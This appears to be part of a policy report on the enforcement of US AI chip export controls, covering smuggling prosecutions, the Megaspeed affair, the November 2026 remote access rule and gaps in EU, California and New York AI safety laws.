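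Sun has admitted part of this, pleading guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A plea agreement dated 12 November requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

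Sun's plea does not establish the size of the scheme. The $2.5 billion in most headlines is the value of the servers the pass-through company bought. Prosecutors trace a smaller amount to China, at least $510 million over a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over an order of 130 servers containing B300 chips. They say 74 of the servers entered China. With eight chips in each server, that is 592 of the 1,040 chips ordered. Counting the whole order as smuggled would overstate the number of chips that reached China by about 75 per cent.

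Like the exchange cases, these cases are biased because they cover only people who were caught. They also overrepresent schemes that passed through the United States, where American investigators can get bank records and search warehouses. Servers assembled in Taiwan and shipped to Malaysia may never enter the United States.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is harder to classify than the smuggling cases because some of its business may have been lawful. The analyst Chris McGuire reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that about three weeks after the October 2023 rule, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a holding company linked to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a newly registered Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia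 cloud provider.

At that point Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Whether those sales were legal depends on two facts that investigators have not publicly established. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company with a Singapore address, its suppliers needed licences from the start. If it was a genuine Singapore company and kept the chips outside China, it could lawfully rent them to Alibaba until the November 2026 rule. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal either way. US authorities allege that Megaspeed did this, while the company says it takes export controls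 seriously and cooperated with inspections (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)).

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and visited it with Singaporean law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it. McGuire suggests one may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist. US rules did not stop Chinese companies from buying AI chips inside the United States. Nvidia's refusal alone had limited effect because companies that build its chips into servers also sold them.

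The affair became a political crisis in November 2026, after reports that a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had targeted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, Chinese Espionage, and the AI Race* (2026)). US intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang, with whom he had a relationship, of ties to Chinese intelligence. Events then moved quickly:

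- On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned. Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips.
- By 17 November US authorities had confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, led by the Justice Department.
- On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed. The same day Nvidia reinstated Huang after its board had consulted senior US officials. An investigation by independent directors continues, and a new board committee oversees export compliance.
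- On 24 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country's own investigation would go on (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)).
- On 1 December two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.
- On 3 December Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

At the Senate hearing, Huang said he believed that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, also quote a Justice Department official as saying the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. McGuire sees, at a minimum, a "massive compliance failure"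 at the company.

Both assessments could be right. US export rules punish a seller who knows of a violation, and being aware that a violation is highly probable counts as knowing. A company can check its customers poorly without knowing of a violation in this sense. Whether Nvidia knew depends on which warning signs its staff saw in 2023 and 2024, and the internal records that would settle this are not public.

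The senators did not learn how many chips Megaspeed received or how many of those reached China. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Estimates of how many chips got through

Researchers can estimate the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They can add up the deals that reporters and prosecutors have described, then multiply the total to allow for deals nobody saw. Or they can take the number of chips sold to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia and subtract the number that known data centres there could hold. The remainder may include smuggled chips, but also chips in warehouses or in data centres that the researchers missed.

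The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate drew largely on press accounts of smuggling networks and evidence of resale in China, so it depends on how much of the trade the press had covered.

The table compares this estimate with one by the research group Epoch AI and one by the Financial Times, which based its figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved.

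| Source | Period | Main figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | Three months in 2025 | $1 billion of chips | A minimum only |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The figures are not directly comparable because the think tank counts chips, while Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents. A B200 counts as more than two H100s, so 50,000 H100s and 50,000 B200s would be 100,000 chips in the think tank's count and roughly 170,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's figure also covers several years, while the think tank's covers one.

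If a server with eight chips sells for $400,000, the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors trace to China would contain about 10,000 chips, as many as the think tank's lowest figure for all of 2024. If the allegation is true, a single network moved that many in a few weeks, so the bottom of the range looks too low, at least for 2025. At the same price, the full $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. Neither calculation helps assess the top of the range.

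The estimates all rely on guesses about hidden trade, and none can be much more precise than its guess. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to count how many chips went to each data centre in Southeast Asia, and a count like this would provide better data. An estimate of smuggling would still leave out a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents, because the chip has not reached China. The company can nevertheless use it for the same work as a smuggled chip.

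### Have the controls failed?

The controls have clearly failed to keep every restricted chip out of China, as Huang's own testimony confirms. A more useful measure of their effect is how much less computing power China has than it would have had without them.

A before-and-after comparison helps little, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls and demand for AI chips soared everywhere. Under the report's measure, the leakage rate depends heavily on the smuggling estimate. If the controls had prevented lawful sales to China worth 2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 would imply a leakage rate of 33 per cent, the low estimate about 15 per cent and the high estimate 80 per cent. In each case the controls would have reduced the amount of compute reaching China, though in the last case by only a fifth of what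 officials would have hoped.

The 2 million is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Before the October 2023 rule, China and the other countries it covered bought 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre products, and Nvidia's worldwide sales have since multiplied.

Smuggled chips matter more when compared with what China has. Epoch AI estimated that they made up about a third of the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Without smuggling, China would have had about a third less, so enforcement matters a great deal even if the controls already partly work.

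China's largest sites are also far smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The controls were meant to cause a shortage of chips. If power or money had been the obstacle, the gap would be weaker evidence that the controls work.

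Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between two countries. China could have many mid-sized data centres, Chinese companies also use computing power abroad, and the owners of smuggled chips have good reason to keep them out of sites that outsiders can study. But if the danger comes from the single biggest training run, the largest site is the relevant measure, and scattered smuggling does less damage than the total number of smuggled chips suggests. An AI company needs thousands of chips in one place to train a leading model, and smugglers deliver them in batches, without support from Nvidia.

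The Super Micro allegations make this less reassuring. If the 2,107 missing servers held eight chips each, they contained nearly 17,000 chips. By widely reported estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, which are much slower. One buyer with all those servers could have trained a GPT-4-class model, which was the best in the world in 2023 but is now far behind.

McGuire judges the controls by how much they lengthen America's lead over China in AI. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that advances in AI threatened some existing encryption and urged operators of national security systems to replace it immediately. If American AI is a year ahead of China's, he argues, the world has less than a year to finish an upgrade it had expected to take a decade. A two-year lead would leave far fewer systems exposed (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call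 for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026)). On this view, controls that some chips get past are still worth having if they add months to the lead. But nobody has measured how many months they add, and Chinese models score close to American ones on public rankings, which suggests that computing power alone doesn't determine the lead.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang and other critics argue that the controls have backfired by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia's chips and software, but once they could no longer count on buying Nvidia's chips, they had a reason to buy Huawei's and help improve them. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed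 its sale again in 2025, which suggests that loosening the controls may not win the market back.

But China was trying to make its own AI chips well before October 2022. It set up a state fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend AI chip for data centres in 2019. Some of the later growth came from abroad. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million chip components for Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies. That output is evidence of evasion, like the smuggling cases. McGuire notes that the November 2026 rule reimposed restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from placing such orders with TSMC and Samsung.

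A rough calculation from the figures above suggests that the controls had not backfired by the end of 2025. If they prevented lawful sales of 2 million H100 equivalents and smugglers replaced 660,000, the controls would have had to cause about 1.34 million of extra Chinese production to leave China no worse off. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million in total, or 1.34 million without the smuggled chips. That remainder includes everything that Chinese companies bought lawfully from Nvidia and everything that Huawei would have made anyway, so the extra production caused by the controls must have been well below 1.34 million.

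The balance could change later, because factories and engineers keep producing after the shortage that prompted the investment has passed. How much it changes depends on whether Chinese companies can get the machines needed to make advanced chips in volume. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates that market and cannot sell its most advanced model to China. The MATCH Act, which McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of the year, would also ban ASML from exporting any of its immersion machines to China, which still relies on this older type.

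## Lawful routes around the chip controls

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent restricted Nvidia chips from a data centre in a third country without anyone breaking US law. For about a year, its foreign subsidiaries may also have been free to buy them.

### Why renting was not exporting

US export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. An American supplier needs a licence to send an H100 to Shanghai because the chip is going to a restricted destination. When a company in Shanghai rents an H100 in Malaysia, only data cross the border.

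Long before it controlled AI chips, BIS advised that its rules did not apply to computing capacity provided through the cloud. It gave this advice in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated software in a similar way. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server did not count as an export, as long as the user could not download the program or receive its code or a licence key.

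That approach protects things that are valuable to possess, but a company training an AI model needs the chips only until the training run ends, and it can then copy the finished model home over the internet. The 2009 opinion was still in effect when BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, so the new controls covered buying those chips but not renting remote access to them.

According to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, BIS could have limited renting indirectly by attaching conditions to export licences. But most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence, so BIS could not impose conditions on them this way. As a result, when BIS began to consider licences for H200 sales to China in January 2026, its rule required Chinese buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026), while a Malaysian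 data centre with more powerful chips had no such duty.

### What Chinese companies have rented

Most of the public evidence comes from journalists. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. The next month the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a later Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

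Nobody has published a total. The INF Tech and Tencent deals together come to roughly 40,000 H100 equivalents, about 2 per cent of the 2 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply for China at the end of 2025. The true share must be higher, because the two deals leave out Alibaba, ByteDance and the billions of dollars of chips that Megaspeed bought. But a contract for 15,000 chips doesn't prove that all of them are running. Tan also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted technology through foreign cloud services, but this doesn't show that they obtained it.

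Some analysts doubt that individual rentals are large enough to matter. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt a leading model but are far too few to train a new one. That is true of today's leading models, but those chips have about two-thirds of the combined speed of the cluster that reportedly trained GPT-4, and Tencent's 15,000 chips have more than four times its speed.

Tan expects Southeast Asia's data centre market to grow to more than $30 billion by 2030, with much of the computing power going to Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years.

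### Subsidiaries abroad and in the United States

The October 2023 rule had covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. But in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which left companies unsure which of the earlier requirements still applied.

A year later, the department issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for Chinese companies' units outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces the opening to the May 2025 announcement and says it was unclear how many chips suppliers had exported in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

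BIS does not accept that there was a gap. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, describes the licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries as already in force. Suppliers who sold to these subsidiaries without a licence broke the law if BIS is right, but their sales were lawful avoidance if the requirement had lapsed. A court would have to settle the question if the government tried to punish one of them, and the answer could depend on what BIS told companies at the time.

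The American route is clearer. A sale from one company in the United States to another is not an export, even if the buyer has a Chinese parent, so BIS has few ways to restrict it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, confirms that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Tan thinks some Chinese companies probably use chips in America already, but the evidence is thin. Chinese companies may prefer other countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

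### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed an interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule. It contains two licence requirements, one based on a data centre's customers and the other on its location.

The customer requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. BIS will consider applications case by case.

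The test resembles the one the CFTC adopted in 2016 for American banks' foreign subsidiaries. Both depend on the parent company, which is harder to change than a contract or a delivery address. BIS also dealt with several ways around the customer requirement, as Morrison Foerster explains:

- Data centres count as one if they share resources and balance their work as a single system.
- The requirement still applies if someone builds an American chip into a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.
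- A change of customers can trigger the requirement. Suppose a Thai data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company. No chip has moved, but BIS treats the change as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence.

The location requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption covers only the location requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it knowingly gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP.

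BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, from the customer requirement because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This deadline probably applies to Tencent's Japanese provider if the service was running before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

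The licence requirement applies to the chip, so BIS's leverage over a data centre depends on whether the data centre has or wants chips that US rules cover. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which overstates the change. In Wiley's reading, BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without abandoning it.

### How many chips are 12 million TPP?

The limit equals about 760 H100s (at about 15,800 TPP each), or 95 eight-chip servers. The newer the chip, the fewer it takes to reach the limit.

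| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are about seven times the limit if they are B200s, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s are 45 times the limit. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a low-volume exception. The new limit is less than half of that, though it applies to access by Chinese companies rather than to purchases.

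A cluster just below the limit could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months and need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The cluster could still adapt existing models, run experiments or answer users' questions.

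TPP measures chips' maximum speed, not the total computing they do over time. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for two years stays below the limit, while one that rents 800 for a month exceeds it despite getting only about a twentieth as much computing. The limit therefore slows the largest training runs more than it restricts the total computing that Chinese companies can rent.

### What the rule leaves out

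The table applies the rules to some possible cases. The rental cases assume that the chips are already in Malaysia.

| What a Chinese company does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model | Lawful | Data centre needs a licence |
| Rents 500 H100s in Malaysia to train a model | Lawful | Lawful |
| Rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to recommend videos | Lawful | Exempt |
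| Buys 2,000 H100s through a Singapore subsidiary | Supplier needed a licence, except perhaps between May 2025 and May 2026 | Supplier needs a licence |
| Builds a data centre in the United States with 2,000 H100s and uses it from China | Lawful | Lawful |

A company could also rent 500 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres, but the chips would suit answering users' questions better than training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models in China and running them abroad. If they do, the rule will have pushed large training runs onto chips in China, where they are scarcer.

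The recommender exemption is hard to police because the same chips can run a video recommender or train a language model. ByteDance, for example, has legitimate uses for a very large recommender system and also develops language models. The operator would have to know what its customer was doing, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work.

A supplier needs a licence under the customer requirement only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. BIS requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, so a supplier can't safely avoid asking. But a customer can use a shell company to hide its identity or a VPN to disguise its location, so even a careful supplier may be deceived. The headquarters test is also open to argument for companies that move their head office out of China but keep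 most of their staff there.

Chips made without American technology fall outside the rule. Tan points out that Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to spare for export, so foreign data centres can't yet easily replace Nvidia's chips. That protection will weaken as Chinese production grows.

Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent or buy in the United States instead. The November rule creates that incentive, but a move to America might still serve the government's aims better than the old arrangement. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and officials could act against a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia. However, the Chinese company would get the computing power either way, so officials who want to slow Chinese AI would gain little.

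### Enforcement and early effects

BIS will struggle to police the customer requirement directly. Tan cites reviews by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that BIS was already stretched by checking hardware exports. An inspector can count the servers in a data centre, but has to read the operator's contracts and records to learn who uses them. The companies that sell chips and computing power will therefore do most of the checking.

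Those companies reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused related loans.

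SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about ten times the value of Tencent's Japanese contract and would pay for access to roughly 157,000 B200s at the same price per chip. The comparison is rough because contracts differ in length.

This is evidence that the rule has disrupted the market, but Chinese companies may not have lost the same amount of computing power. The total includes delays as well as cancellations, and companies waiting for licences may resume their plans. Some customers may also replace a cancelled contract with one below the limit or with chips in the United States. The figures cover only about the first two weeks, when suppliers had most reason to be cautious.

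The pressure may be weakest on data centres that already have all the chips they want. The stated threat is that BIS will restrict future exports to data centres that keep serving Chinese customers after 17 February without a licence. That would matter a lot to an operator planning to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less to one that expects to run its existing chips until they wear out, under a Chinese contract of five to seven years.

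### Objections from industry and host countries

Cloud companies object to the cost of checking customers, and the checks may also lose them business. Tan describes a concern that these costs would lead foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips when they become available. Such a shift could reduce US influence over technical standards in Southeast Asia, where the market for rented data centre space should grow 42 per cent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. The concern is stronger for the long term than for 2027, because Chinese chips are in short supply.

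Tan also expected host countries to resent American control over what happens in data centres on their soil. The location requirement gives them another reason to complain, because a Malaysian company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one. American cloud companies were already investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the exemption could shift more of the market to them.

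BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Governments that want American chips therefore have a reason to cooperate, even if they dislike the rule. Their cooperation would help enforcement, because local authorities can enter buildings and demand records that BIS can't reach on its own.

China can also retaliate. When the United States extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China announced broad limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets, according to Tan, and American weapons manufacturers depend on them.

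### Why the rule took four years

BIS issued the rule four years after its first controls on AI chips. The legal difficulty can't explain the whole delay, because BIS eventually acted under powers it already had. The gap was also already known. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule by saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

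Part of the delay may have been deliberate. Tan suggests that officials saw advantages in letting Chinese companies rent American chips, because renting kept customers dependent on American technology, gave the government some view of what Chinese developers were doing, and preserved a threat it could use later. Parekh similarly argues that Washington chose this system for good reasons. If so, calling the rentals a loophole is misleading for the earlier years, since the government knew about them and had decided to allow them.

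By 2026 officials disagreed openly. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS normally drafts its own rules. McGuire told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end" (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had spent months pushing for action on Megaspeed and chip exports.

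President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). The remote access rule then appeared within days of Jensen Huang's resignation. The timing suggests that the scandal overcame the department's resistance, though The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that officials were already finalising the rule.

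The delay made the rule harder to apply. Operators built data centres and banks lent money on the assumption that renting to Chinese companies was legal, so a ban now causes losses that it would not have caused in 2022. The delay also gave Chinese developers time to train several generations of models on rented chips, and although BIS can stop future training runs, it can't take back the finished models.

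### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to close the gap by changing the law. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. On 12 January 2026 the House passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate had not passed it by early December.

The bill would let BIS control remote access in the same way as physical exports. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. The bill would cover chips in American data centres, which the November rule does not, and BIS could punish cloud providers without identifying a particular shipment or transfer of chips. A statute would also strengthen the agency's position if a company challenged its authority in court.

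The bill would not require BIS to use these powers. A department that resisted the November rule could leave them unused, although just the threat of using them might help in negotiations with China. Tan recommends limiting strict customer checks to blacklisted companies and their affiliates at first, with audits when a customer exceeds a set amount of compute. This would spare most cloud users, such as foreign companies that rent storage or stream films. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that controls on remote access would probably also limit AI development in the United States.

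Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. If the Senate doesn't pass this one before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the House will have to vote on it again.

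## What AI safety laws and company commitments leave uncovered

Chip controls limit who can get computing power, while AI safety laws put duties on the companies that use it to build the most capable models. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The leading AI companies have also made their own safety promises, some of which allow exceptions if rivals are less careful.

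The evidence here is thinner than for chip smuggling. It consists mainly of legal texts, lawyers' readings of them and simulations. These can show that a gap exists, but nobody has documented a case of someone using it for most of the gaps in these laws.

### What the three laws cover

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also act against cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can impose the extra duties on providers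 of models below that threshold.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, which Mätzler describes as demanding in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

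California's SB 53 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a short report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If a developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

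New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to use nearly the same definitions as California's law, including the $500 million revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York's law differs mainly in requiring incident reports within 72 hours and making large developers register with the state's financial regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the regulator has broad power to write further rules, which could close some of the gaps.

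| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP for the extra duties | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Stage of a model's life | Mainly from its release on the market; internal use is disputed | Public report at release; large developers also report on internal use | Same as California |
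| Where | Any provider that supplies the EU | No location test in the definitions | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Models below the thresholds

A compute threshold misses capable models trained with less compute. The figures in the next table come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), which collects them from developers' reports and estimates by Epoch AI.

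| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold | California and New York threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

On these figures, a company could release a model like GPT-5, which was among the best in the world in August 2025, without having to report on it to California. The GPT-5 figure is an estimate, and the state also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the total under the law could be higher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so the newest ones probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

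Better algorithms push in the other direction by reducing the compute needed to train a model, possibly much faster than by half every nine months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about seven months.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts these limits and defends thresholds as a first filter. Regulators can use compute to identify the few models that deserve a closer look, then test those models to find which are dangerous. Capabilities can appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and the ability emerged at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator who waited for proof of danger before requiring tests might therefore get that proof too late.

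That is a good argument for having a threshold, but it depends on keeping the threshold up to date. If the threshold misses a model, nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the mistake. The European Commission can change its threshold itself. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

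The revenue test leaves another gap in the American laws. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion, sells nothing and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its own researchers. It would not need a public report, because it hasn't released the model, or a risk framework, because it has no revenue. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements. Nobody has documented a company using this gap, and a start-up would seldom go without revenue on purpose.

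Regulators also have to rely on what developers tell them. Ansari points out that neither the EU act nor the 2023 US executive order set up an independent way to check reported compute. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could spread a training run above the legal thresholds over many small sites that regulators do not monitor, though this would cost more than using one data centre. The proposed remedy is to make owners register clusters of chips, backed by chip tracking, financial investigations and whistleblowers.

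### Lawful ways to avoid the EU act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, list ways in which companies might follow the letter of the EU act while defeating its purpose. They consider only conduct that would save the company money, and sort it into three tiers, each with a precedent from another field:

- A company can stay outside the act's scope. It might add a human reviewer so that its product arguably no longer counts as an autonomous AI system, or keep the product away from the EU market. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover.
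- A company can claim an exemption, such as the ones for open-source software and scientific research. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules.
- A company can aim for a category with lighter duties. Chrysler imported one model as a passenger car to pay less tax, then removed the rear seats so that it would count as a light truck under looser environmental rules.

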